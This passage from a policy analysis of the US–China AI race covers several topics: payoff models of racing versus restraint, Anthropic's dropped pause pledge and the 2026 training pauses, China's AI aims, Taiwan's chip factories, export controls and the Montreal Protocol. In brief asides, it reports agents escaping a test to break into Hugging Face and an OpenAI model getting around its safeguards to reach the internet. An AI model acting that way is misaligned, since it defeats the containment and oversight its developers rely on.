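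The paper illustrates this with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping to persuade the Americans that they could not catch up. The US Air Force already believed it was far behind, and estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States therefore built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. If Moscow had revealed its real numbers, the United States might not have rushed.

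The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in the same month offers the opposite lesson. It showed publicly that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower, who had given speed little priority, now pushed the American programme to move faster. The United States launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to race. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

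Two further results apply directly to AI. First, states take less care when the losing state's experiments are also dangerous, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test, and a developer in second place could also let agents escape. Second, a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, if the autocracy minds a disaster less than a democracy would.

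Whether the two countries would be safer knowing more about each other therefore depends on how close they are and how decisive the race is. Epoch AI's figures put China about seven months behind, whereas the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months. It also argues that the race has no finish line, since competitors can copy each advance. If that is right, the race is not very decisive, and exchanging test results should make both countries safer. But if AI systems start designing their successors and small leads grow quickly, proof that the other side is close behind could make both countries reckless.

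A trailing country will not necessarily gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another study of risky technology races, finds that a moderately hostile or not very capable country does not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader.

### When fear of disaster changes the game

In an invented example, two governments each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 5. If a catastrophe happens, both get 0.

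With no risk of catastrophe, racing is the better choice whatever the other government does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If a lone advance ends in catastrophe with probability *r*, it is worth 10 × (1 − *r*). When *r* is above 40 percent, that is less than the 6 from mutual restraint, so a government does better to hold back if the other does. If two racers run the same risk as one, racing against a rival who races is worth 5 × (1 − *r*) and being left behind is worth 1 × (1 − *r*), so racing is still five times as good. Above 40 percent, this is therefore an assurance game, in which each government does better to match the other's choice.

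The table gives the payoffs as two governments would see them, one that puts the risk at 10 percent and one that puts it at 50 percent.

| Outcome for one government | It estimates no risk | It estimates 10% | It estimates 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and the other holds back | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both race | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| It holds back and the other races | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

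The less worried government wants to race whatever the other does. The more worried one would prefer that both hold back, but it knows the other will not, so it races too and expects a payoff of 2.5 instead of 6. Inspectors would not help, because the less worried government does not want to comply and would leave or cheat if it could. It would hold back only if it came to see the danger as greater or if someone made racing less attractive. If both governments put the risk at 50 percent, verification would help, because each would hold back if it were at least two-thirds sure that the other would.

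The 40 percent threshold is high because the example treats catastrophe as only slightly worse than being left behind. If catastrophe scored −10, the threshold would be 20 percent, and at −90 it would be 4 percent. A government that sees losing the race as a kind of death, as Bessent seems to when he says "game over", will prefer restraint only if it thinks disaster is very likely. One that expects to survive second place will prefer restraint at a much lower risk of disaster.

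Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much bleaker. In its model, players race however large the catastrophe is, because the winner gains so much and the catastrophe is so widely shared. The invented example gives the same result for a government that expects its rival to race, provided that two racers are no more dangerous than one. The government then faces the same risk of catastrophe whether or not it races, so that risk doesn't affect its choice.

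That proviso matters because, if each country's effort separately carries a 10 percent risk, joining the race raises the total risk from 10 to 19 percent. A government that scored catastrophe below about −35 would then do better to hold back even if the other raced. People often disagree about racing because some think a careless rival has already made the danger as great as it can be, so holding back would achieve nothing, while others think every additional project adds to the danger.

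### What happened to Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a safety promise is the clearest evidence that competition weakens such promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company removed this requirement in a new version of the policy. It argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also cites an executive who saw no sense in promising to act alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

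Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It had expected to know when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but its tests were ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so these tests can no longer show that the models are safe, but passing them doesn't show that the models are dangerous either. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that it could not build the strongest planned safeguards by itself. It cited a RAND report that describes the highest level of protection against theft by state hackers as "currently not possible".

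GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic also promised to match competitors' protections if they worked better and cost about the same. Rivalry therefore seems to have affected only some of its precautions. The company kept those it could maintain alone, and turned some of those it thought it could not into recommendations for the whole industry. The model of rival teams predicts roughly this behavior for a company with close competitors.

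### The pledges and pauses of 2026

Competition did not make slowing down impossible, though. OpenAI paused training its latest models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Amodei's essay that month went further than Anthropic's February policy. Altman and Musk supported it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Alberto, and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators as well. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, evaluate its models and safety practices.

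Employees had already called for a slower pace in a July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, later resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. A letter does a company no direct harm, but AI companies depend on a few hundred elite researchers, whose opinions therefore count for more than those of most employees.

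On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, from November until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security work, began moving more than 100 other employees, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued, so the company would make up some of the lost time.

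Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. He wants the law to require all leading developers to wait about 60 to 90 days. The difference may roughly measure how much competition limits what one company will do alone, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) interprets it that way. But Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment and says he may extend it, so caution about an untried rule could explain part of the difference.

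Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day the decision was announced, UA.News reports. The company had listed them eleven days earlier, after raising $81.3 billion in the largest stock market launch ever. Other good news arrived the same day as the announcement, including a broker's recommendation and the company's entry into a major share index, so the rise does not prove that investors like pauses. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slower development suits the laboratories because each more capable model costs far more than the last, and investors can more easily see how a company will profit if it stops spending on an endless race. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposes a slowdown, but fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his chip company.

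But these pauses were short and came from companies that could bear the delay. OpenAI stopped after an embarrassing failure, and Anthropic gave up about six weeks while smaller experiments continued. Neither has shown that it would accept falling well behind. In their own essay, published on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed raising a limit on the intelligence of AI step by step as safety methods improved. They also wanted rules for the whole industry so that careful companies would not lose to careless ones. They did not say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

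### Rivalry between companies and rivalry between states

The race between US companies and the race between the US and China put pressure on different people. Alberto considers Anthropic and OpenAI so far ahead that other companies will struggle to catch up. If so, each has to worry mainly about the other from month to month, and a Chinese company half a year behind affects their release dates much less. Anthropic's February policy does not single out China either. Its argument about pausing alone applies to any developer that carries on, including another in San Francisco.

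Rivalry has its greatest effect on whether the government will restrain all the companies at once. In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of a stronger version of what became his June order on voluntary model reviews, saying that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way. According to Ferguson, a political group supported by Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has raised more than $125 million and argues that AI rules would let China gain "global AI superiority". About three-quarters of Americans want AI regulated, and so do nearly 80 percent of Trump's voters, so the administration cannot easily say it is only following public opinion.

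Concern about China may sometimes be an excuse. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, opposed the May order, and he has long objected to what he sees as Anthropic's attempts to write rules that protect it from competitors. American developers also gain from the argument. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes how they cite the race when they ask for more power plants, the removal of state regulations and access to copyrighted data. If Congress slowed them all equally by law, they would lose little ground to each other, but they would lose these favours.

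*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as a policy of putting speed first, in which a government avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.) American policy in 2026 fits both parts of this definition, since Washington opposes most domestic rules and restricts China's access to chips. The paper argues that racing is unwise even for a country that cares only about its own interests.

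Ferguson believes that the pressure on companies to race comes mainly from governments, and that a détente between Washington and Beijing would make the companies less ruthless. There is little evidence for this. OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for customers, staff and investors if China had no AI industry. But a détente would remove the main argument against a law that bound them both, and at least some of the companies now seem to want such a law. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, since competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law.

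Rivalry between companies therefore probably does more to set the speed of AI development, and rivalry between countries does more to keep the government from changing it. This may change if Congress becomes more willing to act. Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

The case for racing assumes that a rival is racing too, which several specialists on China doubt. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, says he expects a "diffusion marathon", won by the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy over decades. He bases this view on three past industrial revolutions. Britain led in steam power, for example, but the United States and Germany later overtook it, according to a summary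 of his book by the bank UBS.

China's official plans fit this description. Its "AI+" programme aims to put AI into factories, hospitals, banks and consumer products. Speakers on a Davos panel, summarised in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, said that Beijing sees AI as a way to raise productivity and deliberately plays down the excitement about frontier models. The speakers may have wanted to reassure foreign investors, so their statements deserve some caution. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts China's parallel efforts with an American obsession with AGI. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, expects China to try to profit from its progress in 2026 and warns that rapid adoption could cause social unrest.

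High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) finds that technology executives and researchers in China talk openly about AGI, although policymakers do not seem focused on it. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* shows that some Chinese developers are trying to build AI that improves itself. Some of them expect this to come through "embodied" AI, such as robots that learn by acting in the physical world. In ChinaTalk's view, China leads in adopting AI, the United States leads in self-improvement, and the American lead will soon grow rapidly.

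Companies can also take a government further than it planned. Washington did not set out to build superintelligence either, but American companies are now trying to. If a Chinese laboratory came close to a breakthrough, Beijing might quickly come to see itself as in a race.

The best objection to Ding's view is that China may be concentrating on using cheaper models well because it is short of advanced chips, rather than by choice. A researcher interviewed by Harvard Kennedy School, who agrees with Ding that adoption matters most, says that American restrictions have slowed the leading Chinese laboratories. China may also look relaxed about the frontier because it can closely follow American companies, which pay for the most expensive work. It might behave differently if those companies stopped.

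If China does want widespread use of AI more than superintelligence, an agreement should be easier to reach. In the invented example, if Beijing valued a lone advance at 7 instead of 10, it would prefer mutual restraint once it put the risk of catastrophe above about 14 percent, rather than 40 percent. China would also lose little from an agreement that limited the training of new models but let everyone run existing ones, like the proposal for inference-only chips. It would lose more from general limits on data centres.

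American leaders might not believe any of this. In the late 1950s the United States built missiles to catch up with a Soviet lead that did not exist, and American companies could now be racing against a China that is less ambitious than they fear. Washington could learn a lot about China's ambitions by watching what Chinese developers did with plenty of advanced chips, but US export controls aim to keep them from getting those chips.

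## How Taiwan and its chip factories change the calculation

Export controls on advanced chips depend heavily on the chipmaker TSMC, which makes most of its chips in Taiwan. The United States sells the island weapons but has not promised to defend it against China. A war there would interrupt AI development in both the United States and China, and analysts disagree about whether that makes war less likely or gives Beijing a reason to start one.

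### From Dutch machines to finished servers

American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most AI chips. TSMC prints the designs onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet machines from the Dutch company ASML. Other companies, mostly in South Korea, supply the fast memory the processors need. In a step called advanced packaging, a factory joins processors and memory into one module so they can exchange data quickly. Manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then build the modules into servers.

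TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the world's advanced chips and nearly all of its newest type, the 2-nanometre chip, in Taiwan, according to CNBC figures in UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд* (2026). *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese firms, estimates that Taiwan made about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips in 2025, South Korea 6 percent, the United States 3 percent and China 1 percent. Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at 62 percent, probably because it counts more types as advanced.

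TSMC is moving some of this work to Arizona. On December 4, 2026 it broke ground on the fifth factory of a $265 billion campus near Phoenix. The full plan is for ten chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026). Only the first factory is producing, and it uses a 4-nanometre process that TSMC has used in Taiwan for years. The second should start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, and the third should make 2-nanometre chips by the end of the decade.

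Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from the campus in 2026, and AMD has shipped millions of server processors made there. Most of these are not the specialised chips that train frontier models. Nvidia celebrated its first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Spare capacity is scarce everywhere, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told customers at the December ceremony that he had no more wafers to share.

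China is much further from making its own advanced chips. Export controls keep it from buying ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so its main chipmaker, SMIC, has to use older ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. One large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

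### What Washington lets China buy

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to weaker chips and more kinds of chip-making tools, partly to match Dutch and Japanese limits, and required licences for exports to more countries through which chips might reach China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes these changes.

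Trump loosened the limits in December 2025. CBS News' *Trump says he's letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China* reports that he let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, but not its newer Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue. By then Beijing had told state-linked firms to buy Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

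Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in other countries. The Commerce Department tried to stop this on November 16, 2026, with a rule that took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre gives a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same limit applies to companies from about 20 other places, including Russia and Iran. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

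Several details make the rule harder to get around:

- It counts linked data centres together, and it covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf.
- A data centre that already rents this much to Chinese companies has 90 days to get a licence.
- A supplier has to presume the worst if a data centre will not say who its customers are, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.
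- Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, although American companies operating there are exempt if they report their shipments.

Officials will judge applications for these sales case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The same rule formally abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had sorted countries into tiers but was never enforced. Abolishing it also removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

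The threshold still leaves room for sizeable training runs. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 750 H100s would need about two months to match the compute that DeepSeek used to train R1. A Chinese company renting just under the threshold could therefore build a model of early 2025 quality, and perhaps a better one with newer methods, but it could not come near the scale of GPT-6 Astra's training run.

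Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes a dispute between the Treasury and Commerce departments over why restrictions on Megaspeed came so late. Epoch AI finds that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. Congress is considering several bills, including one that would have officials track chips after they are sold.

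Trump's remarks leave future chip sales to China uncertain. He told Fox News from Shenzhen that he would allow Blackwell sales in "two years or three years", once Nvidia had something better. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* notes that his term ends in January 2029. A day after the summit, he said that he wanted China to get only older chips and would not mind if it got none. But he also said that a total ban would push the Chinese to make their own. The trade-off is real, though Beijing had begun replacing Nvidia's chips even when it could buy some of them.

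China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on November 17, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China has the means to retaliate because it dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero advising Beijing to hold off on new rare-earth controls because they would wreck the trade truce.

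### Do the factories protect Taiwan?

Many Taiwanese call the chip industry a "silicon shield". The argument is that China would not attack a place whose factories it needs, and that the United States would defend those factories because it needs them even more. American imports of AI chips made in Taiwan rose from $6.8 billion in 2022 to $110 billion in the year to November 2025, according to Voronoi, a data-graphics site whose figures are hard to check.

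China would lose a great deal from a war. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between China and the United States over Taiwan would cut economic output in the first year by 11 percent in China, 6.6 percent in the United States and 23 percent in South Korea (Insurance Journal, 2026). Capturing Taiwan's chip factories would not make up for this, since they cannot run for long without foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals, or without engineers, who might have fled.

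But chips would account for only part of China's losses from attacking Taiwan. Most of the damage would come from lost trade, sanctions and fighting, which would have deterred an attack even if TSMC had never existed. China claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. On November 12, 2026, Xi called unification a historic mission and said Beijing wanted to achieve it peacefully, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24tv.

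The shield could even encourage an attack. *Evaluating Taiwan's Tactics* considers ways to deny the factories to an invader, such as demolishing them, sabotaging key machines and evacuating staff, and finds sabotage more credible than demolition. A threat to wreck the factories should deter a government that wants to use them, but it would do much less to deter one that mainly wants to keep their chips from the United States.

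Some critics of the export controls argue that they weaken the shield, because a country that cannot buy advanced chips loses nothing when the factories stop. Under American rules, TSMC already refuses some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers. A rough comparison suggests that the direct effect is small. Losing 11 percent of its output would cost China about $2 trillion, whereas Huang in 2025 put the Chinese market for AI chips at about $50 billion a year. If controls eliminated that whole market, the cost of war to China would fall by about 2.5 percent. Advanced chips matter more to national power than their price suggests, but Beijing would have to value them at many times that price for the controls to lower its expected cost of war substantially.

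TSMC's Arizona factories may have a larger effect in the long run, because they reduce how much the United States needs Taiwan. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that Trump has pressed Taiwan to spread its chipmaking and accuses it of "stealing" the American industry, which the Taiwanese government denies. By the end of the decade, an American president could let Taiwan fall and still have a supply of fairly advanced chips. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, points out that moving production will take years and may not succeed, so the United States still depends on Taiwan for now.

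### Fear of a growing American lead

The most worrying argument about Taiwan is that a state may fight while its chances are still good because it expects them to get worse. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why two states would ever fight when they could agree on the likely result and avoid the losses of war. One of its answers is that a state whose power is growing cannot make a binding promise not to use that power later, so its rival may choose to fight even if nobody plans to attack it. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) generalises this. In his models, bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the declining side would lose more by waiting than by fighting.

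Some invented numbers show how this could apply to Taiwan. Suppose Beijing values control of the island at 100, has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and would suffer losses worth 35 by fighting. War is then worth 50 − 35, or 15. If waiting is worth 25, because China can keep pressing Taiwan and may get what it wants later, Beijing waits. If a growing American lead in AI made Chinese threats less credible and cut the value of waiting to 10, war would become the better choice. Both sides would gain if Washington promised never to exploit its lead and Beijing believed it, but nothing would hold a later president to the promise.

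In this example, the 2.5 percent saving from export controls lowers the cost of war from 35 to about 34, which changes the decision only if the two options are almost equal. The controls would matter much more if they persuaded Beijing that it could never catch up, because waiting would then be worth less. Lawfare describes this route to war, saying that if Chinese leaders concluded that the United States was close to a breakthrough and their own approach was failing, they might look for ways to slow American AI, as Washington has tried to slow theirs.

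For now, several facts count against the argument. China's policymakers do not seem to expect a decisive breakthrough in AI, so they have little reason to fight to prevent one. China benefits from waiting, because its navy has been growing quickly, Trump has been friendly to Xi, and American dependence on Taiwan should fall as chip production in Arizona expands. China also has safer ways to slow American companies, above all its control of minerals, although according to Lawfare this power may diminish as other countries find new suppliers.

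An attack would also be a poor way to remove the American lead, because chips already in American data centres would keep working. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips.

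The argument would become more dangerous if AI began to improve itself quickly and Beijing believed this was happening. A secret American programme could make this worse, because Chinese leaders would have to guess how close it was to that point.

### What a blockade would do to each side's compute

A blockade might tempt Beijing more than an invasion. The Republic of Agora (2025) reproduces a study that imagines Xi weighing his options in 2028. He orders a blockade because sanctions would work slowly, an invasion could fail dramatically, and seizing small islands might drive Taiwan closer to the United States. Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning China could strangle Taiwan without firing shot* discusses a book on defending Taiwan by Eyck Freymann, who sees a greater risk from economic pressure and isolation than from invasion. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores enough natural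 gas for less than two weeks, so a blockade could stop the chip factories by cutting off their electricity.

Published figures allow a rough estimate of how much compute each side would lose. The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of about 17.1 million H100s, according to an annual report on AI covered by Taipei Times (2026). At that rate, the stock is expanding at any given moment by about 1.19 times its current size per year (the natural logarithm of 3.3).

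If nothing left Taiwan and factories elsewhere kept producing at the rate they had when the interruption began, American companies would keep about 9 percent of their supply, the combined share of South Korea and the United States in 2025. China would keep about 41 percent, the share of its AI-server market that WireScreen attributes to domestic chips. After a year, American compute would have grown by 0.09 × 1.19, or about 11 percent. That is normally one month's growth, so the United States would be about 11 months behind schedule. Chinese compute would have grown by 49 percent, or four months' normal growth, leaving China eight months behind.

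The table repeats the calculation for three lengths of interruption. It starts from the 16-fold American advantage that the Institute for Progress estimates.

| Interruption | Delay to American compute | Delay to Chinese compute | American advantage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.5 months | 4 months | 13.5 times |
| 12 months | 11 months | 8 months | 12 times |
| 20 months | 18 months | 14 months | 10 times |

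A blockade would therefore set American AI back further than Chinese AI but leave the United States far ahead. If each doubling of compute adds about 3.25 months of lead, as the institute's figures imply, a year's interruption would shorten the US lead over China by about six weeks. China would risk a war, and the 11 percent fall in output that might come with it, for very little gain.

The assumptions matter more for China's figures than for America's. Huawei needs foreign memory, and a crisis would probably cut it off. If that reduced China's domestic supply by three quarters, China would lose about 11 months too, and the American advantage would hardly change. But the calculation holds Chinese output constant, and China would build factories as fast as it could. The figures for the United States are probably too optimistic, because South Korean factories lie close to the fighting and factories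 in Arizona still depend on suppliers in Asia. Epoch AI's more recent estimate that new capacity doubles every nine months gives almost the same delays.

The interruption could also last much longer than the blockade. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a much bleaker prediction that world processor output would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The post leaves open which country would come out ahead. In a long interruption, that would depend more on who could rebuild the industry than on today's stock of chips. The United States and its allies would have ASML, the main memory makers and a working factory in Arizona, while China would have more experience working without them.

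### How disputes over Taiwan interrupt other talks

Beijing has twice stopped talks on other subjects because of Taiwan. On August 5, 2022, days after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island, Beijing suspended climate talks with the United States. It also cancelled several sets of military talks and stopped cooperation on drugs, cross-border crime and the return of illegal migrants. The climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met that November, but most of the military talks did not resume until after the two met at Woodside a year later.

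The second case involved nuclear arms control. American and Chinese officials held a rare round of talks in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024, and its Foreign Ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, Xi still endorsed the statement in Lima on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. Beijing seems more willing to give up talks between officials than an agreement between leaders, perhaps because ending talks does it little harm and Washington notices.

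Beijing could also suspend an AI channel, which would be most useful in the kind of crisis that has led it to suspend talks before. In 2022 and 2024 China gave up talks that Washington valued, but it did not break off trade, on which its own economy depends. The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, which exposes it to tariff disputes but may shelter it from disputes over Taiwan. The channel would be safer if both governments declared in advance that they would keep it open in any crisis.

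Taiwan came up at all three summits of 2026. In Beijing in May, Xi called it the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to clashes. The Greek site Dnews reports that the White House's account of the meeting omitted Taiwan and that Trump appeared not to hear a reporter's question about it. In September, Chinese officials urged Washington to oppose Taiwanese independence outright, and Taiwan's foreign ministry criticised Beijing's account of the summit, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence*.

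In Shenzhen in November, Xi said that the United States should do the "right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major setbacks in relations. Chinese state media reported that Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* explains that this is the established American wording, which stops short of the "opposes" that Beijing wants. The White House had not issued its own account when these reports appeared, so the remark was known only from China's version. Taiwan's stock market fell 4.4 percent that day, though the Taiwanese government had said beforehand that the island would be a side issue at most.

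Trump could change the US position on Taiwanese independence from "does not support" to "opposes" without giving up any money or chips, and he could be tempted to offer this in exchange for a trade deal or an AI agreement. But the change might make Beijing think that the United States would not fight to defend Taiwan. Supporters of an AI agreement therefore have a reason to keep Taiwan out of the bargain, even if including it would make China more willing to sign.

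### Whether control of the chips would help an agreement

Supporters of binding limits already count on the small number of chipmakers, and the rapid growth of compute strengthens their case. If compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will be about 11 times as large in two years, and about 90 percent of it will come from chips that nobody has made yet. Governments that supervised TSMC, ASML and a few memory makers could therefore control most of the world's future compute without finding every existing chip. They would have to act before other companies learned to make chips as good.

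But all of those companies are in the United States or in countries that depend on it for protection. An agreement enforced through the chip supply would let Washington punish China for cheating, while China's main way to punish Washington would be to withhold minerals or threaten Taiwan. The United States also tightened its controls three days before a friendly summit, so Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that it would keep tightening them after they had signed.

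Taiwan's status is a further problem for Plan A, which would have the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips. They would have to supervise factories on an island whose status they dispute. Taipei would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors, and Beijing would not let Taiwan sign as a state. But the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected Taiwanese nuclear sites under an arrangement that also involves the United States, even though Taiwan has not belonged to the agency since the early 1970s. An international body could inspect chip factories in a similar way, without anyone having to agree on whether Taiwan is a state.

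The United States could also license advanced chips for China on the condition that China put them in data centres American inspectors could visit. China would gain compute that it cannot make, and the United States would see how China used it. That would address two obstacles, because China would no longer face a permanent disadvantage and the United States would not have to rely on Chinese promises. In return, the United States would give up part of its lead. It may not be able to offer this for much longer, since the Senate's AI Overwatch Act, which negotiators were adding to the annual defence bill in late November, would bar Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

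## What climate and ozone agreements teach

Selling China advanced chips on condition that it accepts inspections would partly copy the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which has worked. The protocol let countries keep trading in ozone-depleting chemicals with its members if they agreed to phase those chemicals out. People who want to limit AI often cite it along with the two main climate treaties, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, though the three use very different methods.

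| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Every country phases out ozone-depleting chemicals | Rich countries cut greenhouse gases by about 5 percent on average | Each country sets its own target and reports on it |
| Duration | Permanent | 2008 to 2012, then a smaller second round | No end date, with new targets every five years |
| Cost of staying out | Members stop trading in the chemicals with the country | None | None |
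| Cost of missing a target | Possible loss of trading rights | An extra cut in the next round | None |
| Help for poorer countries | A fund that pays their costs of complying | Payments for individual projects | Climate finance from richer countries |

### Montreal's trade ban and its substitutes

The Montreal Protocol started with 24 countries, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Rich countries phased out CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that the Montreal Protocol gets credit for preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer.

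The Montreal Protocol worked in large part because it banned members from trading CFCs with countries outside the agreement. If only some countries had stopped making CFCs, factories elsewhere could have taken over their customers, which economists call leakage. The trade ban prevented this and left countries that refused to join without suppliers or export markets. The threat was credible because carrying it out would protect members' own industries. Scott Barrett (2008) notes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that members had never needed to do so. Negotiators also planned to extend the ban to goods made with CFCs, such as electronics cleaned with them, but experts judged this impractical.

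The Montreal Protocol limited what each country consumed as well as what it produced, so a country could not comply by closing a factory and importing the same chemicals. Poorer countries had more time, but they had to meet the same final limits. From 1990 a fund financed by rich countries paid their costs of complying, and it had collected $2.27 billion by July 2007.

Barrett, an economist, adds that the starting conditions were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, and replacing the chemicals was cheap compared with the damage they did. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market when it closed the old one. Some of the replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments amended the treaty in 2016 to cut those too. But CFCs also warm the planet, and by one estimate Barrett cites, phasing them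 out had already reduced greenhouse gas emissions four times as much as Kyoto was meant to.

### Kyoto's binding targets

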